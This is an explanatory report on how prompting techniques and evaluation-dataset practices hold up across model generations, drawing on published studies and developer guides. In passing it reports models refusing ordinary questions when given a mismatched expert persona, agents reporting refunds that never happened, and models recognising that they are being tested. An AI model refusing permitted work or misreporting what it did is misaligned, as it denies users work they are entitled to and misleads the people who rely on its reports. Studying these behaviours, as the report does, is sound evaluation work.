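# How well prompting and evaluation-dataset practices last as language models improve

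## What do prompts and evaluation datasets do?

A prompt is the text given to a large language model for a task, and the model produces text in reply. Rewording the prompt can change the reply a great deal without any change to the model. Product builders and researchers have collected many techniques for writing prompts well, and *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024) lists 58 for text alone. To find out how good a model is, people write an evaluation dataset, which is a set of questions with a way of marking the answers.

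People developed their practices for writing prompts and building evaluation datasets around the failings of particular models. Many of those failings have since disappeared or shrunk, and it isn't obvious which practices people should have dropped as a result.

### The parts of a prompt

Suppose an online shop wants a model to sort its incoming mail. The prompt might read:

> Sort the customer's message into one of three departments: billing, delivery or returns. Billing also handles gift cards.
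>
> "My parcel never came." → delivery
>
> "The lamp arrived broken and I want my money back." → returns
>
> Reply with only the department's name.
>
> "My gift card shows a balance of zero."

The opening sentence is the instruction. The remark about gift cards is context, a fact about this one shop that nobody could work out from the customer's message. Then come two worked examples and the requested format, and at the end the message that needs sorting. Schulhoff and colleagues use "directive" for the instruction and "additional information" for the context, because "context" also means everything a model processes at once. (The limit on that amount is the model's context window.)

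A prompt can omit some of these parts. One example in the survey has no instruction. It pairs the English word "Night" with the Spanish "Noche" and ends with "Morning", so the model has to infer that the task is translation. Other prompts are many pages long, because the term covers any documents the user supplies as well as the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer sends with every request.

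Worked examples in a prompt are called few-shot examples. Without its two examples, the shop's prompt would be zero-shot. Asking the model to write out the intermediate steps before naming a department would be chain-of-thought prompting. Developers train reasoning models to produce such steps before answering, without being asked, and often the user can only set how much of this reasoning the model does.

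A model needs a harness as well as a prompt to look up the order and pay the refund. The harness is software that gives the model tools, memory and context and runs it in a loop, feeding the result of each action back in until the job is finished. People call a model running in such a loop an agent.

### From a question to a score

The gift-card message can also serve as a test. The evaluator stores the prompt with the right answer, "billing", and the pair makes one item. The reference answers for all the items form the answer key. (For a programming task, the key may be a set of tests that the code has to pass.) The model responds to the prompt, and a grader compares the response with the key. Here the grader can be a few lines of code that check for an exact match, so "billing" earns a point. If the shop has 200 such messages and the model gets 170 right, the score is 85%. A benchmark is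 a fixed set of items with a rule for scoring them.

An exact-match grader can reject a correct answer. If the model had replied "This one is for billing", it would have scored zero. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a real case in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. On CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce published research results, the grader rejected "96.12" because the reference answer was "96.124991…".

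Grading an agent is more complicated. For a refund task, Anthropic outlines a grader that checks the shop's records to see whether the refund went through, checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, and uses a second model to judge the conversation's tone against written criteria. The grader checks the records because an agent may report a refund that never happened.

Models also vary from run to run, so evaluators give each item several trials and then have to choose how to combine the results. If an agent has a 75% chance of succeeding on each of three independent trials, the chance that all three succeed is 0.75³, about 42%, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.25³, about 98%. The same agent can therefore score 42%, 75% or 98% on an item, depending on whether the evaluator cares about consistency, the typical attempt, or getting one good solution out of several.

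Two further terms concern what a score can tell anyone. Elicitation is the effort that evaluators put into prompts, tools and repeated attempts to bring out the best a model can do; with too little of it, a low score may reflect a bad prompt. A human baseline is the measured performance of a described group of people on the same items under stated conditions. Without some baseline, as NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, a reader can't tell whether 10% is a strong result or a poor one. (NAAIMES is a network of AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union.)

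### Three jobs of an instruction

At first sight, whether an instruction in a prompt stays useful for later models depends on why the writer included it. An instruction can *specify*, *compensate* or *adjust*.

Specifying means stating what is wanted or supplying a fact that the model lacks. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* gives the example of a developer whose product reads replies aloud. The developer could write "NEVER use ellipses", but it is better to explain that a text-to-speech engine will read the reply and can't pronounce them. No matter how capable the model is, it has no way to infer that the engine exists.

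A prompt can compensate for a model's weakness. Some older Claude models used tools too rarely, so developers wrote instructions like "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when...". Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 respond more strongly to the system prompt, and Anthropic warns that this wording may make them use tools too often. It recommends a plain "Use this tool when...", which keeps the condition specifying when to use the tool but drops the emphasis that compensated for the older models' weakness.

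A prompt adjusts a model when it changes a default behavior that isn't wrong but doesn't suit the purpose. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 writes longer replies than its predecessors, so developers who want short replies should ask for them, and Claude Fable 5.1 gives fewer progress reports during long tasks, so developers who want more should ask for them. The guide also offers one wording that makes a model make changes on its own initiative and another that makes it wait for a clear request.

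Anthropic suggests thinking of the model as a brilliant new employee who doesn't know the firm. This comparison is a fair first test of what a line in a prompt is for. The employee would still need to be told about the speech engine, but wouldn't need instructions in capital letters. She might also need to be told that her memos are longer than the office likes, though the next new employee might write memos that are too short.

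Instructions that specify the task should keep their effect however good models get. Instructions that compensate for a model's weaknesses should lose their effect as models improve, and may start to do damage. Instructions that adjust a model's default behavior should follow no trend, because their value depends on where the next model's developer sets that default.

This division by job is a way to sort evidence, not an established taxonomy. Schulhoff and colleagues instead group techniques by form (worked examples, written-out reasoning, splitting a problem into parts), and one form can serve several jobs. Few-shot examples are hard to classify for this reason. Researchers often describe a model as "learning" from them, but Schulhoff and colleagues consider that word misleading, since the examples may only indicate which of the model's existing skills the task requires. Few-shot examples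 can specify the task, as when they show what the shop means by "returns", or compensate for a model's weakness, as when they help it through arithmetic it would otherwise get wrong. Nobody can tell which they are doing just by reading the prompt.

The distinction is unclear in other cases too. A request for short replies also specifies what is wanted, and it counts as adjusting only because a model that was already brief wouldn't need it. Whether something is "a fact that the model lacks" also depends on what the harness lets the model find. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) is best known for reporting that the company cut over 80% of the system prompt of its programming agent, Claude Code, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. It also advises developers not to write down what the model could find in the project's files.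 So even specifying instructions can become redundant, unless they contain information that exists only in someone's head or in a place the model can't reach.

### Two kinds of dataset practice

Similarly, some test design practices make a measurement valid no matter who takes the test, while others work only as long as the test-taker is weak.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* sets two conditions for a valid measurement: the ability has to exist, and differences in it have to cause the differences in responses. Neither condition depends on how capable the test-taker is. Many ordinary dataset practices follow from these conditions, and those below would apply just as well to a school exam. Anthropic wants tasks clear enough that two experts, working separately, would reach the same verdict on a response. It also recommends a reference solution for each task, a known answer that passes every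 grader and so proves that the task can be done. NAAIMES says that evaluators who tune a prompt should use different items from those behind the reported score. It suggests starting with two to five items for first experiments, 70–80% of the set for tuning and 20–30% for the final run. It counts mixing the tuning and final items among the most common and consequential mistakes, because a prompt fitted to the final items inflates the result.

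Other practices depend on the limits of the model being tested, usually unintentionally. Anthropic tells teams starting out that 20 to 50 simple tasks are enough, because early changes to an agent have large effects that show up in small samples. Once the agent is good, the remaining gains are too small to detect with the same 50 tasks. An answer key that lists one acceptable outcome works while the model is less resourceful than the person who wrote the key. On τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the one in the key, but the grader failed the model.

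Several of the standard worries about benchmarks belong on this side of the line:

- Saturation is the state in which leading models score so near the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them. In Stanford AIMS Lab's terms, differences in ability have stopped causing differences in the responses. It can come quickly, as on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems where scores went from 40% to over 80% in a year.
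- Contamination is exposure of a model to test items or answers, in training or during the test. A question with its answer on a public web page is safe from a model that can't search the web, at least during the test itself.
- Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. NAAIMES treats it as a threat to whether results carry over to ordinary use, since the cues that give a test away are mostly absent there.

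Keeping test questions secret is harder to classify. Examiners have long locked up exam papers, so secrecy looks like a rule for any test-taker, but a test needs more of it when the test-taker is better at finding or remembering answers. No official scheme settles such cases. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft that the US standards institute NIST opened for comment until March 2026, described consistent practices in this area as "only beginning to emerge".

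### What would show that a practice lasts

Plausible reasons for expecting a practice to last or fade are cheap. The evidence that counts is the practice's effect, with it and without it, on one model after another. For a model *m*,

effect(*m*) = score of *m* with the practice − score of *m* without it.

If a practice's effect persists from older models to newer ones, the practice has lasted so far. An effect that shrinks towards zero suggests that the practice compensated for a weakness in older models, and a negative effect means that the practice now does harm. For an adjusting instruction, the "score" would be the reply's length or how often the model stops to ask a question.

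Complete comparisons of this sort are rare, and the evidence is usually partial but suggestive. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up long tasks too early as its context window filled, so engineers made the harness clear the window from time to time. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 no longer did this in the same harness, and that the resets "had become dead weight". This is the pattern to expect of a compensating practice, but neither account gives scores for Opus 4.5 with and without the resets, and both come from the company that sells the model.

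Other figures in Anthropic's article either compare one model with and without a practice or compare several models using the same practice. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 45.3% to 61.6% when it could filter the output of its own tools. This result covers only one model, so it can't show a trend. The article also reports BrowseComp scores for three models using compaction, in which a model summarises its earlier work so it can continue in a fresh context window. Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43% however large its compaction budget was, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. Compaction seems to have been useless to the weaker model but valuable to the stronger ones, which would be a fourth pattern, an effect that grows as models improve. However, the article doesn't give starting scores for the two Opus models, and some of the rise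 from model to model must come from their being better at the search itself.

Even a complete comparison can overstate how much a technique's benefit has shrunk when the benchmark is nearly saturated. Suppose worked examples raise an old model's score from 60% to 80% and a new model's from 97% to 98%. The gain falls from 20 points to 1, but the new model had only 3 points left to gain. The share of errors removed falls much less, from a half to a third. Differences of about a point may also be noise, and better statistical methods can help measure that uncertainty. NIST analysed 22 leading models on three benchmarks with generalised linear mixed models and found that, in many cases, this method estimates a score's uncertainty more precisely than current techniques do.

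What the experimenter holds fixed also matters. NAAIMES calls for identical marking in every comparison but allows prompts to differ between models when the aim is to find each model's best performance. An old prompt's failure on a new model shows only that its wording is outdated. To show that the technique is outdated too, an experimenter has to write the best version of it for the new model and find that this doesn't help either.

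Dataset practices need a different check, because their purpose isn't to raise a score. A grader lasts if its marks still agree with those of careful experts when the responses come from a stronger model. NAAIMES already tells evaluators to compare automatic marks with human ones on a representative sample, but a sample of last year's responses isn't representative of a better model's, because it contains last year's mistakes and few of the unexpected right answers that the better model might give.

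## Which prompting techniques have lost their effect?

Five well-known techniques have had enough testing to judge: asking for step-by-step reasoning, giving worked examples, assigning an expert persona, making threats or promises, and repeating the prompt. As models have improved, the effects of these techniques haven't all changed in the same way, and some of the techniques may never have had an effect.

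### "Let's think step by step"

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a language model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. The usual explanation for why this worked is that a model writes its reply in small pieces called tokens, and each new token depends on the text before it, so later steps can use earlier results. A model that has to give the answer to a long sum immediately must do the whole calculation before it writes anything. At first, people got models to write steps by including solved problems in the prompt.

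Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, showed that adding "Let's think step by step" after each question could produce much of the same improvement. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Other phrases did well only if they encouraged reasoning. On MultiArith, "Let's think" alone gave 57.5%, while "Don't think. Just feel." gave 18.8% and "Abrakadabra!" gave 15.5%, about the same as adding nothing.

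The sentence didn't help on every test. It made little difference on two sets of easy arithmetic problems, and it lowered the score on CommonsenseQA, a quiz about everyday knowledge, from 68.8% to 64.6%. On StrategyQA, another commonsense test, there was an apparent gain from 12.7% to 54.8%, but the model scored 54.3% without any reasoning when the researchers used a different phrase to ask for the final answer. With the same change of phrase on MultiArith, the sentence still raised the score from 22.7% to 79.3%.

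By 2024 people were using chain-of-thought prompting for many kinds of tasks. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers to see where it helped. Asking models to reason in steps raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or tracking a coin through several flips, 12.3 on maths and 6.9 on logic. On other tasks, the average rose from 56.1 to 56.8, which the researchers did not count as an improvement because the longer answers also take more computation. Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets gave similar results. On MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, as much as 95% of the gain came from questions with an equals sign in the question or the reply.

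Sprague and colleagues also found that the steps mainly helped models carry out calculations. Models did even better when they wrote a plan and had a separate program do the calculation. So a harness with the right tool could already make the instruction unnecessary.

### How training took over the instruction

Developers were also building models to write out their reasoning steps without being asked. Sprague and colleagues noted that by 2024, ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 did this by default on reasoning problems. Reasoning models take this further, and the company DeepSeek described one way to train them in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

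DeepSeek started from a base model and put every training question into a template that told the model to reason first and answer afterwards. The model produced 16 responses to each question. A program checked each final answer, or ran the code if the task was a programming problem, and gave one reward for correctness and another for keeping to the format. Nothing rewarded the reasoning itself. The training algorithm then compared each response with the others in its group:

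advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) ÷ group's standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 responses are right. Without the format reward, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right response has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the right responses more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Reasoning that tends to end in a right answer becomes more common, even though nobody showed the model how to reason.

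During training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses became much longer. In effect, DeepSeek trained the model to work in steps without being asked, so a user who adds "think step by step" is asking for something it would do anyway.

### What the request adds now

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School measured how much asking a model to think step by step still helps (*The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, 2025). They used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and asked eight models each question 25 times per condition. In one condition they told the model to answer directly without explanation or thinking, in another they told it to think step by step, and in the third they gave neither instruction.

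In the five models without built-in reasoning, asking the model to reason step by step raised the average score over the direct prompt. The gain was 13.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 11.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 4.4% for GPT-4o-mini (not statistically significant), with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro between the highest and lowest. It also made some models less consistent. On the strictest measure, which counts a question only if the model gets it right every time, Gemini 1.5 Pro's score fell by 17.2%.

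Two of the three reasoning models improved slightly, o3-mini by 2.9% and o4-mini by 3.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash got worse by 3.3%. Requests took 20–80% longer, an extra 10 to 20 seconds.

Even the larger gains overstate the technique's benefit, because they are measured against a prompt that forbids thinking and so also reflect the harm of suppressing reasoning steps. When the researchers added no instruction, many of the models wrote out some steps anyway, so someone who normally just types in the question should expect a smaller benefit than 13.5%.

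Salah and Muneer (2026), in *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models*, came closer to isolating the effect of built-in reasoning because they used a model whose reasoning can be switched on and off. They tested Grok-4.1 on 39 olympiad-level maths problems, with and without "Solve this step by step", at four settings of temperature (the amount of randomness in the model's choice of words). With reasoning on, the plain prompt did better at two settings, the step-by-step prompt at one, and they tied at the other. Salah and Muneer conclude that the best prompt depends on the temperature, but they ran each combination only once, and the gaps were two or three problems. Over all four settings, the model answered 87 of 156 problems correctly with the plain prompt and 85 with the step-by-step prompt.

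Turning reasoning on made a far bigger difference. The model got 172 of 312 answers right with it on and 23 with it off. Even if all 23 came from the step-by-step prompt, that prompt would have worked in only 15% of its attempts, compared with 55% when reasoning was on. On problems this hard, asking the model for steps was no substitute for training it to produce them. The required answer format may have weakened the request, though, because the paper's sample step-by-step response gives the final answer before the explanation.

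### Worked examples

In a small test of how few-shot examples help, Kojima and colleagues placed solved examples from a commonsense quiz before maths problems. When both were multiple-choice, these irrelevant examples raised the maths score from 22.4% to 31.9%. Real maths examples raised it to 39.0%, so the irrelevant ones provided more than half of the gain. When the answer formats differed, they provided only about an eighth. Some of the benefit therefore came from the format, but not all of it.

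Examples without written-out steps did little for maths in 2022. Eight of them raised text-davinci-002's accuracy on GSM8K from 10.4% to 15.6%. The same eight with steps raised it to 48.7%, compared with 40.7% for "Let's think step by step" without examples. Two years later, Sprague and colleagues found that chain-of-thought prompts performed about as well without examples as with them. The models and tasks were different, but it looks as though newer models no longer needed examples of step-by-step reasoning.

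The evidence on reasoning models conflicts. *Challenges in Ensuring AI Safety in DeepSeek-R1 Models* (2025) advises against using few-shot prompts with DeepSeek-R1, saying they degrade its performance on complex tasks. Yet in *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the same model's accuracy at sorting Amazon reviews into five levels of sentiment rose from 76.77% with no examples to 91.29% with 30.

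Both could be right, because the examples may be doing different jobs. A hard maths problem usually contains everything the model needs, so someone else's solution may just be a distraction. The line between a four-star and a five-star review is a convention, and a model that hasn't seen any examples has to guess where it falls. (The same goes for examples that show a style of writing.)

### Old and new models on the same coding tasks

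Most of these studies tested a mix of models at a single point in time. In *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026) of the University of Rostock instead ran the same prompts on three pairs of older and newer models. The tasks were Python functions from real open-source projects, and tests checked whether each function worked. The researchers dropped tasks for which a model had returned no usable code, which left 195, and ran each prompt three times.

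They compared a plain request with four techniques:

- Few-shot prompting added two pairs of inputs and outputs.
- Chain-of-thought prompting asked the model to explain its answer step by step.
- Contrastive chain-of-thought prompting also gave examples with right and wrong explanations. The researchers made the wrong ones by shuffling the variables, numbers and function names in a right one.
- Program-of-thought prompting, in an adapted form, asked the model to express its reasoning steps as code.

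The table gives the average number of tasks each model passed with the plain request, and how many more or fewer it passed with each technique.

| Model | Plain request | Few-shot | Chain-of-thought | Contrastive | Program-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.7 | +8.3 | −1.0 | +6.7 | −6.0 |
| GPT-4o | 82.7 | +2.3 | −1.7 | +7.7 | −2.7 |
| Qwen2 7B | 72.0 | −4.0 | −2.3 | −3.7 | +0.3 |
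| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.7 | +1.7 | −1.0 | +4.7 | −1.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 67.7 | +7.3 | +6.7 | +4.3 | +5.3 |
| Mistral Large | 79.3 | +9.3 | −3.0 | +9.7 | −3.3 |

For the GPT models, the gain from few-shot examples shrank from about eight tasks to about two, while the contrastive gain persisted. Rudyk and colleagues report these gains as percentages of the plain-request result, which makes them look larger. GPT-3.5's few-shot gain is about 10% by that measure but 4.3 points on the 195-task score.

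The drop is also less certain than it looks. The Rostock study partly repeats an earlier one by Khojah and colleagues, which also tested GPT-4o. On the same 195 tasks, the earlier study's few-shot examples raised GPT-4o's score from 47.7% to 51.6%, a gain of 3.9 points. The Rostock study found a gain of only a little over one point. These two results for the same model differ by almost as much as the gains for the older and newer GPT models. If the earlier measurement is the better one, the few-shot gain hardly shrank.

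The other pairs don't show a general decline either. Few-shot examples hurt Qwen2 slightly, helped Qwen2.5 slightly, and helped both Mistral models. Mistral Large has about 123 billion parameters and Mistral 7B has 7 billion, so the two models differ in size as much as in generation. Plain chain-of-thought prompting helped only Mistral 7B. It had no effect on GPT-3.5, so its failure to help GPT-4o on these tasks doesn't show a decline.

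It's hard to tell why the contrastive prompts worked so well. Rudyk and colleagues suggest that the prompts add new information, but the wrong explanations are scrambled versions of the right ones, and it isn't obvious what a model could learn from those. The study didn't test the right explanations alone, so they may have produced the whole gain.

Khojah and colleagues gave the model the function's signature, which plainly adds information because it lists the inputs the function must accept. Of the techniques they tested, the signature and few-shot examples had the clearest effects on correctness. It makes sense that a signature would help, since a model can't reliably guess from a description how the rest of the project will call the function.

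None of the six Rostock models is a reasoning model. To limit contamination, the researchers chose only models whose training data ended before the source of the tasks came out in February 2024, which ruled out recent models. A 2025 study by Wang and colleagues, summarised by Rudyk and colleagues, included a reasoning model, o1-mini, and found that such models often did as well or better with simple zero-shot instructions.

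### Expert personas, threats and tips

The argument for prompts like "You are a world-class physics expert" is that expert personas are correlated with approaches more likely to produce right answers, so mentioning one should lead the model towards those approaches. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all recommended personas in their guides.

*Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), also from Wharton, tested eight expert personas and three ignorant ones on six models. It used GPQA Diamond and 300 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with 25 trials per question. On GPQA Diamond, no expert persona reliably improved any model's accuracy, even when the expertise matched the question. On MMLU-Pro, five of the six models showed no significant improvement with any expert, and there were nine significant drops in accuracy. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which improved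 with five of the experts, including by 8.9 points with the engineer. The newer Gemini 2.5 Flash didn't improve with any of them.

Some personas did harm. When a prompt made Gemini 2.5 Flash an expert in the wrong field, it declined to answer in over 10 of every 25 trials, usually on the grounds that it lacked the relevant expertise. o4-mini did worse on GPQA Diamond as a layperson, as a young child and as a toddler who believes that the moon is made of cheese. It seems that a persona can stop a model from using knowledge it has but can't give it knowledge it lacks. (Oddly, the young child raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 9.8 points. But with 11 personas, six models and two benchmarks, the odd fluke is to be expected.)

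The practice of promising models tips or threatening them spread mostly by anecdote. Developers told each other about system prompts that worked better with a promised tip or a death threat, and Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that "models tend to do better if you threaten them". In *I’ll pay you or I’ll kill you*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested eight such additions to prompts on five models, using GPQA Diamond and 100 engineering questions from MMLU-Pro. The additions included offers of a thousand dollars and a trillion dollars, and threats to punch the model, report it to HR and kick a puppy.

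Of 80 comparisons between prompts with additions and the plain question, 15 were statistically significant. Chance would produce about four at the usual 5% threshold, so the additions had some effect. But 14 of the 15 came from two Gemini models, and some additions made performance worse. One addition was an email threatening to shut the model down, and the Gemini models sometimes responded to the email instead of answering the question.

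A prompt about earning money for a mother's cancer treatment produced the only notable gain, close to 10 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash on the engineering questions. The persona in that prompt may have helped more than the sad story, because the prompt begins "You are an expert at academic questions" and Gemini 2.0 Flash was the model that improved with expert personas.

On individual questions, scores rose by as much as 36 points or fell by as much as 35, which may explain why the anecdotes persist. Some of this variation is noise. If a model gets a question right half the time, two batches of 25 trials with identical prompts will differ by at least 16 points about a third of the time. Getting a better answer after trying a threat on one question is therefore almost no evidence that threats work.

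### Repeating the prompt

*Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025), a paper from Google, proposed giving the model the whole prompt twice. In most language models, a token can draw only on the tokens before it, so if the answer options come before the question, the model processes them without knowing what the question is. When the prompt is repeated, the model can draw on all of the first copy as it processes the second.

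Seven models were tested in February and March 2025, with instructions not to reason. Repeating the prompt significantly improved results in 47 of 70 tests and significantly worsened them in none, although the threshold for significance was lenient (p < 0.1). The gains were larger when the answer options came before the question, as the theory predicts. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops didn't help, so the extra length wasn't responsible for the gains.

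The most dramatic result came on a task that the researchers had designed to show off the technique, in which the model had to find the 25th name in a list of 50. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's score rose from 21.33% to 97.33%.

*Asking Again and Again* (2024) had found no benefit from repeating only the question. The two results are compatible. When the question follows a passage, the model already has the whole passage in context as it reads the question, and repeating the question doesn't let it process the passage again with the question in context.

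When Leviathan and colleagues asked the models to think step by step, repeating the prompt brought 5 wins, 1 loss and 22 ties. They expected this because a model's reasoning often starts by restating parts of the prompt, which makes the user's second copy redundant. They add that reasoning models often learn to do this in training.

### Better models or different training?

A technique could lose its effect because models become more capable in general, or because developers train them to do what the technique was used to elicit. General improvement should weaken all techniques that compensate for weaknesses, whereas specific training should weaken them one at a time. In the second case, an otherwise capable model would still need the old prompt if it lacked the relevant training.

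None of these studies separates the two explanations cleanly, but for chain-of-thought prompting the evidence favours the training explanation. Kojima and colleagues compared models of different sizes in 2022 and found that "Let's think step by step" did nothing for small ones. The gain grew sharply with size, while scores without the sentence hardly rose. The general explanation would predict the opposite, although size is only part of capability. The gain shrank once developers had trained models to write out steps without being asked.

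The repetition experiment supports the same conclusion. Most of the benefit of repetition disappeared when Leviathan and colleagues asked the same models to think step by step. The models' underlying capability had not changed, but reasoning made the repetition redundant. Repetition should therefore do little for a model trained to reason by default.

The Rostock study gives a weaker hint that few-shot examples have lost some of their effect. They helped GPT-4o less than GPT-3.5. The two models did almost equally well with the plain request, so the smaller gain can't be because GPT-4o was already solving more of the tasks. If the drop is real, it probably reflects a change in how the model uses examples.

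Training can also strengthen a technique's effects. Search Engine Journal describes a preprint on expert personas in which models with more training in following instructions were more sensitive to the personas. Personas improved these models' safety and tone the most, but also reduced their factual accuracy the most.

A better test would save copies of one base model at intervals during reasoning training and measure each technique's effect on every copy. DeepSeek came close when it tracked its model's AIME score throughout training, but the published curve doesn't compare prompts with and without the request to reason, so it can't show when the request stopped mattering.

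## Why can old instructions harm a stronger model?

An instruction that a model no longer needs can still do harm. Developers wrote many of their instructions for models that ignored some lines and misread others, and a newer model may follow the same lines more closely than anyone intended. The damage is often slight. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* describes the model as working well with prompts written for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Even so, both Anthropic and OpenAI now tell developers to review their old prompts and remove parts of them.

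### Loud instructions and literal readers

An emphatic instruction that got an older model to use its search tool often enough can make a newer, more responsive model search unnecessarily. Anthropic therefore advises developers to soften lines like "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

Milder wording can have the same effect. Anthropic says that "If in doubt, use [tool]" makes Opus 4.6 overuse tools. It also suggests replacing "Default to using [tool]" with "Use [tool] when it would enhance your understanding of the problem", which gives the model a condition for using the tool instead of only pushing the model towards it.

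Repeating an instruction has much the same effect as emphasizing it. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6*, a prompt that repeats "ask first" or "wait for approval" can make the model ask permission for safe and expected actions. OpenAI recommends stating the policy once and naming the safe actions, such as reading files and running tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* also recommends reserving words like ALWAYS and NEVER for rules that have no exceptions, such as safety rules and required output fields.

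A rule written without emphasis can also cause problems if the model takes it literally. Developers who use a model to review code often write "only report high-severity issues" to avoid trivial complaints. Anthropic warns that Opus 5 might follow this instruction literally and report fewer bugs. A developer who sees the shorter list may wrongly conclude that the new model is worse at finding bugs. Anthropic recommends asking the model to report everything and then filtering the list in a separate pass.

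An old instruction can also do harm because the developer changed the model's default behavior, rather than because the model is stronger. GPT-5.6 and Opus 5 are both stronger than their predecessors, but GPT-5.6 writes more briefly than GPT-5.5 by default, while Opus 5 is wordier than the model before it. OpenAI therefore warns that an old "Be concise" can make GPT-5.6's replies too short, while Anthropic recommends adding much the same instruction for Opus 5.

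### Contradictions and repeated checks

Long prompts accumulate rules from different people, and these rules sometimes conflict. When Anthropic read records of its staff using Claude Code, it found single requests that contained both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". The contradictions came from the system prompt, the user's request and skills, which are instruction files that the agent loads for particular jobs. Claude usually worked out what the user wanted, but had to think harder to do so.

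OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* warns that when a task has conflicting instructions, a higher reasoning setting can make the model overthink, search unnecessarily and produce worse output.

Claude Code's old system prompt told the model to write no comments by default and never more than one short line. Anthropic knew this was wrong for some users and for some very complex code, but accepted this because older models wrote so many incorrect comments. The new prompt tells the model to "Write code that reads like the surrounding code" and to match its density of comments. The old rule conflicted with the surrounding code in projects full of long comments.

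Telling a stronger model to verify its work can make it repeat checks it already does. Many prompts contain a line such as "include a final verification step for any non-trivial task", or tell the model to have a subagent (a helper agent that it starts itself) check the result. Opus 5 checks its work without being told, so these instructions cause a second round of checking. Anthropic recommends deleting them and says this reduces wasted tokens "with no loss in quality". It says the same about removing separate verification steps from the harness, but gives no figures for either.

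This advice doesn't apply to every strong model. Anthropic's general guide still recommends asking models to check their own work, with Opus 5 as the exception. For long tasks, Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* recommends explicitly telling the model to verify its work at intervals, using subagents that start with a fresh context.

An old instruction may also run into a new policy. Opus 5 and Fable 5 might decline a request to write out their reasoning word for word, because Anthropic has added safeguards against people extracting it. On Fable 5, such requests can end up with the older Opus 4.8 instead. A line that once improved the answer can therefore cost the user the stronger model. (Asking for a short explanation of the answer is still fine.)

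### The "Prompting Inversion"

Most of this comes from developers' guides, which give few measurements. But Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, tested three OpenAI models on school maths problems from GSM8K, using three kinds of prompt. The first was the question alone, and the second added "Let's think step-by-step". The third, which he calls "Sculpting", told the model that it was "a pure mathematical reasoning engine", and that it must work step by step and not use common sense or outside knowledge that the problem didn't supply.

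| Model | Problems | Bare question | Step by step | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 100 | 86% | 91% | 93% |
| gpt-4o | 100 | 88% | 93% | 97% |
| gpt-5 | 100 | 97% | 99% | 97% |
| gpt-5 | 1,317 | 94.00% | 96.36% | 94.00% |

The rules beat the step-by-step prompt on gpt-4o but lost to it on gpt-5, a reversal Khan calls the "Prompting Inversion". The gpt-5 result has stronger support. The gpt-4o figures come from a random sample of 100 problems, with one attempt at each, so the rules led by only four problems. Even if the prompts differed on only those four, all four would favour the same prompt by chance one time in eight. On gpt-5, Khan ran nearly the whole benchmark, and the rules produced 79 errors against the step-by-step prompt's 48, a gap that chance would rarely produce.

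So there is decent evidence that the rules cost gpt-5 something compared with the step-by-step prompt, but only weak evidence that they ever helped gpt-4o more than that prompt did. The rules also did no worse on gpt-5 than the bare question. And despite the paper's title, asking for steps still raised gpt-5's score by over two points. (There is some doubt about which model this was. Khan identifies it as a preview dated October 2024, ten months before OpenAI released GPT-5.)

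Khan's scoring method could have affected the comparison with the bare question. The scoring program looked for "Final Answer:", which only the rules prompt required, or for an answer in a box. If it found neither, it took the last number in the reply, so it would read "160 minutes (2 hours and 40 minutes)" as 40. Khan says that the program read over 99% of replies successfully, but any such mistakes would mostly have lowered the scores of the two prompts that didn't ask for "Final Answer:".

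To find out why the results changed, Khan read every error on the 100-problem sample. With the step-by-step prompt, gpt-4o made seven errors, and he attributed five to misread wording or irrelevant everyday knowledge. In one problem, a host needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of the guests won't come. The model allowed for the absentees twice and bought 9 bags instead of 12. When given the rules, it interpreted the wording literally and got the right answer.

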